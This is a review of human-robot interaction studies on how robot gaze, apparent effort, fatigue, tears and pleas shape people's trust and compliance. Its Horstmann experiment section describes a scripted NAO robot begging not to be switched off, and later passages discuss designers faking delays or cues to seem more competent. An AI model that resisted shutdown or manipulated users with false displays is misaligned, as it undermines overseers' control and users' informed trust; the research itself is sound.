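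In two trials in the middle part of the experiment, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square, yet trust rose during this part in all three groups, including the one that saw no cues. Only nine of the 28 people who had cues noticed the errors. Trust had already fallen during the first, error-free part, perhaps because the arm took curved paths that some people mistook for faults. One participant thought it was "faking" a movement towards the wrong square. Trust may then have recovered as people got used to the arm, despite the false cues.

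Two later studies by the same researchers, published together in 2026, had a different result. *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?*, a summary by Pupil Labs, which makes the eye-tracking glasses used in the studies, describes the same basic task with Sawyer. When the cues became misleading, people looked less at the screen and more at the moving arm. Their trust fell sharply, then gradually recovered once the cues were correct again. The second study repeated the first with new participants and found the same pattern.

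This is better evidence about calibration than the shell game provides, because the cue's reliability changed during the session and people's trust changed with it. Their eye movements show that they also changed what they relied on. Trust moved in the right direction, although a trust rating cannot show whether it moved by the right amount. The 2025 experiment adds that people can adjust their trust to misleading gaze only if they notice that it has misled them, and a busy worker watching a tablet may not notice.

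Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found in *The robot eyes don't have it* that eyes on collaborative robots brought marginally higher trust but lower performance. Adding a face to make a robot more acceptable may therefore worsen performance, even if it raises trust.

### Do eyes make a robot seem to have a mind?

Eyes may also affect trust indirectly, by changing how people perceive a robot's mind. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) describes two online experiments in which Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster tested whether eyes change this perception. They distinguished agency, the capacity to think, plan and control oneself, from experience, the capacity to feel. They used an AI image generator to make pictures of realistic humanoid robots, each in one version with eyes and one without.

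In the first experiment, 200 adults each rated 24 images on a scale from one to nine. According to heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, the questions covered topics such as self-control, telling right from wrong, emotion and consciousness. Participants rated robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports that eyes made a greater difference for childlike robots than for adult-looking ones.

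The second experiment used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words into paired categories. Fifty-one people sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted words about experience, such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". Both groups were faster when robots with eyes shared a category with words that imply a mind. According to Tampere University, this suggests that eyes affect people before they consciously reflect. But people can quickly associate eyes with "emotional" without believing that the robot has emotions.

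The participants saw only still images and came from Western, English-speaking countries. They did not make any decisions with a robot's help, so the results do not show that eyes increase reliance on robots.

*Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot* (Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier laboratory experiment with a real robot, NAO. The researchers seated 68 people in front of NAO, with a window between them that switched between opaque and clear. Each time the window cleared, NAO's head either faced the person or pointed 65 degrees to one side. The researchers introduced NAO to one group as an autonomous social robot and to the other as a remote-controlled machine, but a computer turned its head in both cases.

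Direct gaze produced a stronger early brain response linked to processing faces, and more activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, whether NAO had been introduced as autonomous or as controlled by somebody else. A later brain response, linked to attention, was stronger for direct gaze only in the group told that NAO was autonomous. Linnunsalo and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which bodily responses to NAO were weaker when people believed that it could not see them. People's beliefs about a robot therefore affect some of their responses to its gaze.

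### When gaze informs people and when it only presses them

Gaze gives useful information when it varies with something a person needs to know and the person can read it. Geminoid's and Sawyer's gaze usually met the first condition, but people misread both robots' gaze at least some of the time. In the 2014 shell game, NAO faced the student at random, so its gaze didn't indicate whether its advice was good. The gaze still changed how quickly and accurately people responded.

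In an experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, people played a strategic game in which two simulated cars drove towards each other and each player chose whether to yield. Robohub, a robotics news site, reports that players decided more slowly when iCub made eye contact than when it looked away, even though its gaze was irrelevant to the task. They may have been thinking harder about what iCub would do, or trying to ignore its eyes. In the World Economic Forum's *How a robot's gaze can affect the human brain* (2021), the researcher Wykowska said designers should work out in which contexts such a response is desirable.

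The roles of the two robots may explain the opposite effects. NAO had asked a question, which gave people a reason to answer quickly. iCub was an opponent, so players had a reason to search its face for a clue to its next move. No experiment has yet compared the two situations using the same robot.

When a robot looks at a user to show that it is their turn to speak, it gives them useful information but may also make them feel rushed. In the shell game, NAO's spoken question had already told students that it was their turn, so turning its head added pressure but no new information. For difficult decisions, Stanton and Stevens suggest that "it may be best for robots to look the other way."

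## Do displays of effort and fatigue change how people treat a robot?

People feel that they should keep contributing to a shared activity when a partner has put effort into it. Székely and Michael (2018), in *Investing in Commitment*, call this a sense of commitment. Their example is a guest who wants to leave a party early but may stay for a few more hours if the host has obviously gone to great trouble over the food. Commitment differs from trust, which concerns what a person expects from a partner rather than what the person is willing to give. A robot that appears to work hard could therefore gain people's time and patience without seeming more reliable.

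### A dull game with an absent robot

Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019), in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, tested this idea at the University of Warwick with 26 people aged 18 to 28, 17 of them women. The researchers told each player that they would connect over the internet to iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot in a laboratory in Genoa. Players first watched two videos of iCub practising. In one, its fingers pressed arrow keys while it faced a screen. In the other, it reached for a keyboard with both hands, and the researchers later added the sound of clicking keys.

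The human player and the partner played Snake, steering a snake around a screen to collect apples. The human moved it left and right, and the partner moved it up and down. Before each of 20 rounds, the partner had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, a character puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Stars appeared on the screen one after another, as if iCub were working out the characters, and then the answer appeared. In ten rounds, the captcha had three characters and the animation took four to eight seconds. In the other ten, the captcha had 12 characters and the animation took 16 to 20 seconds.

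The researchers had programmed the animation in advance, and an algorithm steered the snake, with occasional random mistakes to make its play seem human. There was no robot in the game and no captcha to solve.

Each round grew duller over time. For the first ten seconds, new apples appeared immediately. After that they appeared after a delay of 40 frames, or about 2.4 seconds, which doubled every ten seconds, so someone who had played for a minute would wait more than another minute for the next apple. Apples earned no points or money, and players could end the round at any time by pressing the space bar. The researchers measured commitment as the time until that key press.

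Players kept playing for 83.5 seconds on average after a hard captcha and 74.0 seconds after an easy one, a difference of about 13%. The effect was medium-sized (*d* = 0.54, *p* = 0.011). People played for less time in the second half of the session, but there was no sign that the gap between hard and easy captchas shrank. Since few apples appeared that late in a round, players must have spent most of the extra time waiting.

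The result excludes six other people who stayed in each round so long that they completed too few rounds in the hour, and who may have been the most committed players. Székely and colleagues also did not report asking anyone whether they had believed the distant robot existed.

### Effort or waiting?

A hard captcha took about 12 seconds longer than an easy one. Players might have stayed longer after a hard one because they had waited longer and wanted the round to be worth the wait, regardless of what they thought of iCub. Székely and Michael had already tested this explanation with the same game, in three experiments with 26 people each. The table compares these experiments with the one using iCub.

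| Who solved the captchas, as players understood it | Seconds played after a hard captcha | Seconds played after an easy captcha | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in the next room (2018) | 85.5 | 78.3 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| An algorithm (2018) | 99.1 | 98.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| The player (2018) | 82.7 | 85.3 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| iCub (2019) | 83.5 | 74.0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Players who knew that their partner was an algorithm also waited longer for hard captchas, yet they played for almost the same time after hard captchas as after easy ones. Players who solved the captchas themselves put in effort as well as time, but they did not play longer after hard ones either. Both results count against the idea that waiting alone kept people playing.

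As with the glances of Geminoid and Robovie, however, showing that the effects of iCub and the algorithm differ requires a direct comparison, which Székely and colleagues did not report. The published figures allow a rough one. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for their tests, hard captchas raised playing time by about 0.05 with iCub and 0.006 with the algorithm. Dividing each effect by its *t* value gives standard errors of about 0.018 and 0.012. The difference between the effects is then

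$$t \approx \frac{0.05 - 0.006}{\sqrt{0.018^2 + 0.012^2}} \approx 2.0$$

This result is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance. The published averages are rounded, so *p* could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.08. The evidence that iCub's effort mattered more than the algorithm's is therefore suggestive at best.

Even a clear difference between the two experiments would be hard to interpret, because they differed in more than what players believed about their partner, which Székely and colleagues describe as the only difference. The algorithm experiment recruited from student organisations in Budapest, and its captchas always took exactly four or 16 seconds. Its players also persisted longer overall than iCub's partners, which could be chance or a sign that the two groups differed from the start. A better test would randomly assign people to a robot or an algorithm and vary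 the wait separately from the captcha's difficulty.

The same display had a less certain effect in a later experiment with a supposed human partner. Székely, McEllin and colleagues (2026), in *True grit*, told 29 people that someone in the next room was solving the captchas. The participants then did a tedious task, pressing the space bar for every digit except 3. People tend to slow down after a mistake, and the researchers predicted participants would slow down more when their partner had worked hard. Neither of the two tests planned in advance found a difference (*p* = 0.29 and 0.36), though the sample was smaller than intended.

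An exploratory analysis did find the predicted effect, but it had about 6,000 degrees of freedom from 29 people. Like the analysis of heartbeats in the breathing-robot experiment, it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

The researchers acknowledge that their captchas cannot separate a partner's effort from the difficulty of the task. In their earlier work, people consistently rated spending longer on a captcha as more effortful. If people judge effort partly by time, a designer might be able to suggest effort with a delay alone.

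### A robot teacher that slows down

In two other experiments, iCub was in the room and its apparent effort was more useful to the participant. It demonstrated a sequence of five meaningless movements for the participant to copy, and demonstrated it again if the participant failed. Each movement in the repeat took 39% longer than before in one half of the session and 25% less time in the other. The researchers treated the slower repeat as a sign of greater effort.

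The slower repeat helped people learn. Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2019) tested 21 adults in *An adaptive robot teacher boosts a human partner's learning performance*. In the first half of the session, a slow repeat improved recall by 35 percentage points, or nearly two of the five movements, compared with 8 points for a fast one. Participants also rated iCub as more helpful when it slowed down, although seven later said they had noticed no difference between the two halves. The higher ratings were justified, since a slow demonstration is easier to follow whether or not it tires the teacher.

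Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, then asked whether people would repay the robot's help. Thirty-five adults took turns with iCub as teacher and learner. When teaching, they drew five-letter words in the air, and iCub asked them to repeat most of the words regardless of how well they had drawn them. The researchers measured whether people drew more slowly and paused for longer the second time, as a patient teacher might.

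iCub's own patience had no significant overall effect on people's drawing speed (*p* = 0.41) or their pauses (*p* = 0.087). The paper's claim of a boost rests instead on the order of the two halves. People who had the hurried iCub first and the patient one second went on slowing down for it throughout. People who had them the other way round stopped doing so in the second half. In support, the researchers report a significant interaction between iCub's behaviour and the order in which people experienced it (*p* = 0.007 for speed).

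That statistic does not show that people repaid iCub's patience. Each person had both conditions, one in each half of the session, so an interaction between condition and order is arithmetically the same as a change from the first half to the second. It would appear if everyone took less trouble as the session went on, and on average both groups did slow down less in the second half. Evidence for an effect of iCub's behaviour would be a reliably larger drop in the group whose robot became hurried. Testing for that difference is equivalent to testing the overall effect of iCub's patience, which was not significant. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so people may still have repaid iCub's patience a little.

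### Robots that look tired

There is much less evidence on displays of fatigue than on gaze. The five-page conference paper *Interaction with the Mercurial Robot* (Iwasaki, Gushima and Tamaki, 2019) presented a work-assisting robot that expresses tiredness.

The direction of the effect is unclear. A slumped robot might make people feel sorry for it and take over some of its work, or it might make them doubt that it can finish the job. The first response would resemble the commitment that Székely and colleagues studied. The second would be a loss of cognitive trust, which would be mistaken if the robot slumped on a timer while its motors and battery were fine. An experiment would need to measure both responses and compare a tired-looking robot with a fresh-looking one that works equally well.

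Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024), in *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, come close to the first possibility. They recruited 220 people online and showed them a robot that became less and less able to do a shopping task while telling a funny, sad or neutral story. At several points, they asked participants whether they were willing to help. The sad story significantly influenced people's willingness. But the robot declined in all three groups, so the comparison shows the effect of the story, not of the visible weakening. Agreeing to help a robot in an online study also takes no effort.

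Researchers know more about how people react when a robot actually runs out of energy. In *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI*, Deshmukh, Lohan and colleagues (2018) placed a wheeled robot with an expressive head in a university office for three working weeks. It carried a phone to five employees' desks, passed on messages and gave reminders. The battery lasted about three hours and took about as long to recharge, so the robot was on its charger for 55% of the time that people were at their desks.

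The employees found this frustrating. Of their 38 remarks about recharging, 25 were negative, eight from the second week and 17 from the third. One employee said, "I think she's having a bad day," on a day when the robot did little but charge. The robot had no behaviour meant to soften the interruption, but this employee still attributed a mood to it. The remark may have been a joke, and the group's complaints grew despite it.

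In a second study in the same kind of office, Deshmukh and colleagues found that explanations, apologies and politeness could make a robot's recharging more acceptable. Unlike an apology, which is a social display, an explanation gives people useful information, such as why the robot has stopped and that it will come back.

Deshmukh and colleagues also describe two robots whose designers presented charging as a bodily need. Users of Paro, a robotic seal, could plug a charger shaped like a baby's dummy into its mouth, which gave them the impression of caring for it. QRIO, a small humanoid that spent time with toddlers, acted as if asleep when its battery was low. This cue was state-linked, so a child who saw it could correctly conclude that the robot would not play for a while. Waseda University's *WAMOEBA Group* page describes a robot, WAMOEBA-2, that similarly bases its emotional expressions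 on its physical state, including motor temperature. If a robot's complaints of soreness were not linked to its physical state, they would give users no information about when it needed to stop.

### Does a slow answer look like hard work?

A delay is the simplest display of effort, since the designer only has to make the machine wait. Research on websites suggests that it can work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating sites. When a site showed the work it was supposedly doing, people sometimes preferred a longer wait to getting identical results instantly. One technique was to replace the usual progress bar with a running tally. The effect was partly due to reciprocity, as people who thought the site had made an effort for them felt inclined to give something back, much as Székely and Michael's party guest does.

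*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. Participants judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when it produced them slowly, and they were less willing to rely on them. When the forecaster was human, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate.

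Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both human forecasters and algorithms. They thought prediction was difficult for people, so a slow human forecaster seemed careful, but they thought it was easy for an algorithm, so its extra effort did not suggest a better answer.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, while Efendić and colleagues measured whether people thought a prediction was accurate. A traveller can appreciate a site that seems to search every airline and still doubt a program that takes a long time to make a simple forecast. The travel site also showed users what it was supposedly doing, whereas an unexplained pause gives them no such information.

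These differences cannot explain everything, though. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite of what Efendić and colleagues found about accuracy. Park and colleagues were interested in consequential decisions, such as whether to grant parole, and people may expect even a computer to need time for those. If so, the effect of a delay depends on how hard people think the task is for the machine.

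A newer New York University study is consistent with Park and colleagues' findings. According to Washington Square News (2026), it suggests people may see slower answers from AI systems as more thoughtful. Tan, one of the researchers, pointed out that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow." Yin, a colleague, noted that participants were under no time pressure. Someone waiting for a robot to fetch a dropped walking stick would probably judge a delay less favorably. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns of undue trust in slow systems and raises the question of whether designers who adjust timing this way should tell users.

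These studies all concern websites and software, so they do not show how people interpret a pause by a physical robot. The game with iCub resembles Buell and Norton's websites more than Efendić's algorithms, because players could watch the supposed work and knew what it was for. They also believed they were playing with a humanoid, so they may have judged its effort as they would a person's.

A bystander who infers that a paused robot is busy will be right if its software is still planning a route, but wrong if a timer is holding back a finished answer. Even when the delay is real, it is poor evidence of accuracy, because a long calculation may mean that the software has checked more options or that the problem is unusually hard. If the problem is unusually hard, people ought to trust the answer less.

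### Movements that show what a robot cannot do

Effort can be more informative when it appears in the robot's movement. If a robot grips a heavy box and pulls upwards without success, a coworker can see that it is trying to lift the box and that the weight is stopping it. Had the robot just stopped, the coworker could not tell whether it had crashed, finished or misunderstood the instruction.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way to generate such movements automatically. Their software searches for the motion within the robot's physical limits that most resembles doing the task successfully. In a user study, these movements helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it could not do it, improved their opinion of the robot, and made them more willing to work with it in future.

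The attempt serves no mechanical purpose, since the robot cannot do the task, but it is still a valid cue as long as the robot makes it only when it reaches a real limit. Its effect on trust is also easier to defend than the captcha display's, because people who know that a robot cannot lift heavy boxes can stop relying on it for those and keep relying on it for light ones, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity.

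A successful lift can also show onlookers roughly how heavy an object is, because people lift heavy and light objects differently. A robot's motors may be powerful enough to lift a heavy bottle and a light one in the same way, which would give no warning to a person about to take the bottle. Sciutti, Patanè and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Object Weight from Human and Humanoid Lifting Actions*, designed simple lifting movements for iCub based on the features that people use to judge weight. Without any training, observers judged weight from the robot's movements about as well as from a person's. Although the robot's apparent strain was artificial, it reflected the object's real weight, so a person could prepare to take it.

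Timing and gaze can also affect how competent a robot seems while it is still learning. In the online experiment reported in *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* (2021), 167 people imagined that they had taught a robot the physical task it was practising. The researchers varied where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and what kinds of pauses it made. These changes systematically affected how people perceived qualities such as the robot's confidence and eagerness to learn.

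Such impressions could guide teaching if they matched the robot's actual progress. A robot could pause at the steps where its software was least certain, so the teacher would know which part to demonstrate again. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose the pauses and glances to see what impression they would make. A robot that always used the most confident-looking combination could lead its teacher to stop the lessons too early, and one that always hesitated could waste the teacher's time on steps it had already learned.

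## What happens when a robot shows distress?

A robot that pleads or sobs gives people a reason to stop what they are doing to it, whereas one that slumps may only be showing that its battery is low. Experiments on distress therefore usually record whether people stop. Two such experiments with adults used NAO, the small humanoid robot also used in the shell game.

### A robot that objected to being switched off

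In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested 85 people in Germany, nearly all students and 56 of them women. Each spent about ten minutes alone with the robot NAO, first planning a week's activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The participants thought they were testing an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing NAO's replies from a script. In one version, NAO chatted and joked, and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the other, it politely recorded each answer and moved on.

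A voice over the loudspeakers then announced that the data had to be saved, which might take some time, and that participants could switch off the robot if they liked. The experimenter had pointed out the button for this earlier, among other functions, but had never mentioned that they could choose whether to use it. With 43 of the participants, NAO immediately said "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark.

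Of the 43 people who heard NAO object and say it was afraid, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13 to 43, so the plea clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain. Seven in ten of those who heard the plea still tried to switch NAO off. Whether NAO had chatted with people beforehand made no significant difference to their decision.

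The style of the earlier conversation affected how long people hesitated, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. When NAO objected after a businesslike conversation, people took 14.4 seconds on average to reach for the button, compared with 6.2 seconds after a friendly one. Without an objection, the averages were 4.3 and 5.1 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the objection puzzled people who had so far seen only a machine doing a task.

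The 14.4-second average may not be typical, since its standard deviation was 15.4 seconds, which suggests that a few very long waits raised it. It also excludes everyone who left the robot on, and those people were presumably the most reluctant to switch it off. A long pause may not indicate sympathy, either. The robot's objection delayed people who were keen on technology but had little effect on others, and the researchers think the enthusiasts may have been waiting to see what NAO would do next.

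The 14 people who left NAO on gave their reasons in writing, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

Some of the others may have thought they were following an instruction. Participants rated the loudspeaker announcement on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), and the average rating was 2.9.

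### A robot that sobbed over its tower

*How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) tested whether a robot could talk a person out of an unethical command. Earlier work had looked at how children view a robot that protests, while this study examined whether adults would change their behavior.

Students at Tufts University in the United States commanded NAO to knock down towers of coloured cans. They were told that they had to topple at least one of three towers and that the more cans fell, the better. Before the task began, each student saw NAO place the last can on the red tower, raise its arms and say it was very proud of its work.

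In the protest condition, when the student first ordered NAO to destroy the red tower, NAO said that it had just built the tower. At the second order, it said that it had worked really hard. At the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and made a sobbing noise. If the student gave the order a fourth time, NAO walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and sobbed again around the moment the tower fell.

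| Experiment | What NAO did | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeyed without protest | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Protested about its own tower | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Protested about its own tower | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | Protested about another robot's tower | 14 | 7 |

(The paper's discussion implies seven rather than eight for the second experiment. Either way, about half of the 37 students who met a protesting robot spared the tower.)

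The first experiment alone is weak evidence. Its *p*-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same data gives 0.087. Combining all three protest groups brings the two-sided value below 0.01, but the students in the later experiments were not randomly assigned alongside the ten who heard no protest.

The protest also made people less comfortable. On a scale from 1 to 9, students in the first experiment rated their comfort in ordering the red tower's destruction at 5.0 when NAO protested and 8.5 when it obeyed. Some students tried to bargain, although their instructions listed only four commands that NAO could understand. One offered to help rebuild the tower. When asked what they would do differently next time, one student said they would spare the tower because destroying it "made the robot cry", and another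 said they would knock it down first to see how the robot's mood changed.

### When an experimenter insists

Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Unlike in the two experiments above, an experimenter urged participants to punish the robot's mistakes with stronger and stronger electric shocks. The participants showed compassion and discomfort, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's corresponding experiment, where the victim was a man pretending to be in pain, 40% did.

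In another study, all participants obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot called a Microbug with a hammer, and most of them giggled or laughed as they hit it. The Microbug was a simple machine, so they may never have seen it as a social partner. Still, the results suggest that people easily set aside sympathy for a robot when a person in authority tells them to harm it.

People also react to a robot's apparent pain when they can do nothing about it. Horstmann and colleagues review research in which people watched a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy-like dinosaur robot. The viewers showed increased physiological arousal and said they felt concern for the robot. A brain-imaging study found similar patterns of activity in regions linked to emotion whether people watched someone mistreat Pleo or a human.

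### Tears added to photographs

In *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions*, Yasuhara and Takehara (2023) added tears to photographs of four robots. In the first of two studies, 50 Japanese undergraduates rated how strongly the robot in each picture was experiencing six emotions, from 0 to 100. Sadness averaged 77 with tears and less than 50 without, an effect size of *d* = 3.42. Tears also raised ratings of fear (*d* = 1.27), disgust (0.44) and surprise (0.30), and lowered ratings of happiness (−0.73). They did not significantly change ratings of anger.

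In the second study, 56 undergraduates saw the same pictures with a short story. In one story, people had just decided, in front of the robot, to dismantle it the next day. In the other, its rental period had ended and it was leaving the family it had lived with. Students then rated statements such as "I would offer support to this robot". Tears raised these intentions to help by *d* = 1.05 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.38). They also made the robot seem warmer (*d* = 1.24) and more helpless (2.07), and made students feel more connected to it (1.47).

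The effects are this large partly because of the study's design. Every student saw each robot both with and without tears, so the tears were the obvious thing to respond to. This kind of effect size is also large whenever nearly everyone's ratings move in the same direction.

Yasuhara and Takehara conclude that a robot's tears make people want to help it more, partly because the robot seems warmer and more helpless and people feel more connected to it, as with human tears. But the students gave all these ratings together, so the analysis cannot show that feeling connected came before the wish to help. In addition, one of the three questions about helplessness asked how sad the robot looked, so the helplessness rating partly measured perceived sadness.

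Yasuhara and Takehara's participants also saw pictures instead of meeting a robot in person. As in the online study by Frederiksen and colleagues, agreeing to help took no effort. The researchers note that they did not measure whether anyone would actually help.

### What the Yansyn-X2 has shown

Robots with physical tears already exist. Yasuhara and Takehara mention one with tear sacs in its eyes, which a Japanese university developed in 2021. Its developer hoped people would find it easier to cry around it, so the tears were meant to help the user rather than to get help for the robot.

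A commercial robot that can cry appeared in 2026. Vătu's Engadget article *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (2026) describes the Yansyn-X2 as a humanoid that can cry during emotional conversations. *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt* (PCWPlus, 2026), a Hungarian report based on Engadget's, gives more detail about how the robot's maker, the Chinese company Yanxi Technology, demonstrated it at the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai. Someone asked the robot whether it could cry, and a few seconds later its face turned sad and a single tear appeared in its eye.

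According to PCWPlus, the crying has three stages. Software analyses the tone and content of the conversation, a mechanism moves the silicone face to match, and tiny fluid channels deliver a drop to the corner of the eye. The demonstration is evidence that the face and tear mechanisms work, but it hardly tests the software, because a program that only detected the word "cry" would have passed too. A real test would compare how often the robot cries in unscripted conversations that are sad and in ones that are not.

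Even if the software works as advertised, the tear would depend on what the user says and how they say it. Users could infer from the tear that the program had classified the conversation as sad, but not whether the robot was sad.

上海黄浦's *用10个动人瞬间，和2026外滩大会说再见* (2026), a round-up of photographs from the 2026 Bund conference (外滩大会) by an account for Shanghai's Huangpu district, describes people laughing as they wiped away a lifelike robot's tears. It does not name the robot. The people were both comforting a machine and enjoying the joke.

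### Three explanations of compliance

People might spare a distressed robot because they believe it suffers, or they might do so out of social habit, without believing this. Horstmann and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation called the media equation, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, robots and other media. A third possibility is that people comply with a robot's request because there could be a practical reason for it.

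The practical explanation fits both NAO experiments better than it first appears. In the German experiment, a voice had just said that the data still had to be saved, and the robot's remark that it might stay dark could have sounded like a warning that the robot would not restart. Two of the people who left the robot on said they were afraid of doing something wrong. In the tower experiment, the red tower had apparently taken a long time to build, and someone in the laboratory might have wanted to keep it.

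Briggs and Scheutz tried to separate belief from social habit by asking students what they thought of the robot. In their second experiment, those who destroyed the tower were more inclined to think, correctly, that NAO was remote-controlled, rating this 7.6 out of 9, compared with 4.4 among those who spared it. This fits the belief explanation, since a remote-controlled robot has no feelings to hurt. But the students answered after making their choice, and some may have adopted the belief to feel better about the robot's sobbing.

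The third experiment fits less well, because the students saw NAO as more autonomous overall but did not spare the tower more often. Those who spared it did not differ from the others in how autonomous they thought NAO was, or in how uncomfortable they felt. Most students who met a protesting robot felt uneasy, whether or not they went on to give the order, so an emotional reaction alone does not explain who spared the tower.

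The researchers also varied whether the robot in front of the students had built the tower. If students wanted to protect the builder, they should have been more willing to destroy the tower when that robot had not built it. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the display of distress mattered more than the identity of the victim. But the two groups had only 13 and 14 students, so the true difference could be more than 40 percentage points in favour of the builder, or more than 20 the other way. The same work went into the tower in both cases, so the result is not evidence against the practical explanation.

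The German participants' written reasons don't show which of the three explanations is right. "I felt sorry for him" may express a real belief about NAO or may be the ordinary way to describe a reaction to a pleading voice. Wanting to respect its will fits all three. The chatty version of NAO had talked at length about its likes and experiences, but people who chatted with it were no more likely to leave it on, which hints against the belief explanation. However, only 14 people left NAO on, too few to rule out a moderate effect of chatting.

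A few changes to the switching-off experiment would make it easier to tell the explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the number of people who leave the robot on.

| Change to the experiment | Belief that it suffers | Social habit | Possible practical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people beforehand that every participant hears the same recorded plea | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls |
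| Assure people that switching off cannot harm the robot or the data | Stays about the same, as the robot still seems afraid | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Replace the fearful plea with a flat statement that saving is not finished | Falls | Falls | Stays the same or rises |

The predictions are not exact, because a participant might leave NAO on for several reasons, such as pity and worry about breaking it. But comparing the three changes would show which motive accounts for most of the effect. Neither NAO experiment included any of these changes.

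### Sparing a robot without trusting its abilities

People can have any of these motives without being confident in the robot's skill. They might leave NAO on and still ignore its advice about which cup hides the object. The German team used questionnaires on how intelligent and how likeable people thought NAO was, but analysed only the one on likeability. Feeling for a robot may not make people more forgiving of its mistakes either. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid when it is expressive.

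The tower experiment comes closest to measuring how people judge a robot's ability. In the first experiment, students rated the protesting robot as less cooperative than the obedient one (6.1 compared with 8.7 out of 9), but rated its comprehension much higher (7.9 compared with 4.1). A robot's objection to an order does suggest that it understood the order. But NAO's extra lines were scripted, and it understood other commands no better, so people could overtrust the robot if they relied on that impression in a new task.

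Users can also be right to hold back when a robot protests. Briggs and Scheutz hoped that robots might one day protest against harmful orders. Users could then learn from the protest that an order was harmful, whether or not the robot felt anything. The robot would have to detect harm reliably and protest only then. In their experiment, the colour of the tower triggered the protest instead. They also warn that robots could use the same displays to steer people towards harm, and that people might give a machine care they would otherwise give to someone able to suffer.

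## Do these cues make people trust robots too much?

In 2012, psychologists and roboticists at Northeastern University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Cornell University published two experiments on trust. They wanted to know which gestures show that a stranger is unlikely to cooperate, and whether people respond to the same gestures when a robot makes them.

In the first experiment, 86 students talked in pairs with a stranger for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat. They then played a game for money. Each player had four tokens, each worth one dollar if kept or two dollars to the partner if given away. If both players gave everything, they earned eight dollars each, but a player who kept everything while the partner gave everything earned 12 dollars. Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give.

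Students who had met face to face guessed more accurately than those who had only typed (*p* = 0.05), although the two groups were equally generous. The researchers used videos of the conversations to pick out four gestures: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. No single gesture predicted how people played, but the four together did. The more often people made these gestures, the fewer tokens they gave and the fewer their partners gave them.

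The link was weak. Four extra gestures went with giving only 0.15 fewer tokens and receiving 0.13 fewer. The researchers had also chosen the set of four gestures partly by looking at the same data, which tends to make a prediction look better than it is.

The second experiment replaced one of the players with Nexi, a humanoid robot with a mobile face and arms. Sixty-four people from the Boston area each talked with it for ten minutes while two hidden operators controlled it. Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times with 31 of them, and moved just as much but made other gestures with the remaining 33. The woman who provided Nexi's voice did not know which set of gestures each person was seeing.

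People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about 0.74 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, but they did not like it any less. In the study's statistical model, each one-point drop in trustworthiness was associated with giving Nexi about 0.19 fewer tokens. By lowering trust, the gestures therefore reduced giving by only about 0.14 tokens out of four (0.74 × 0.19).

In people, these gestures may accompany unease or reluctance to cooperate, which also affects how someone plays the game. The experimenters assigned Nexi's gestures at random, so the gestures didn't predict how the robot would play, yet people still adjusted their trust.

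In the Nexi experiment, a simulated cue lowered trust, but designers can exploit the same mistake to raise it. People often fidget without noticing, which is partly why fidgeting can give them away. A programmer can leave fidgeting out of a robot's behavior, so an unreliable robot need never look shifty. The researchers suggest that robots could build trust by making or avoiding particular gestures.

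### A robot that looked sorry for dropping an egg

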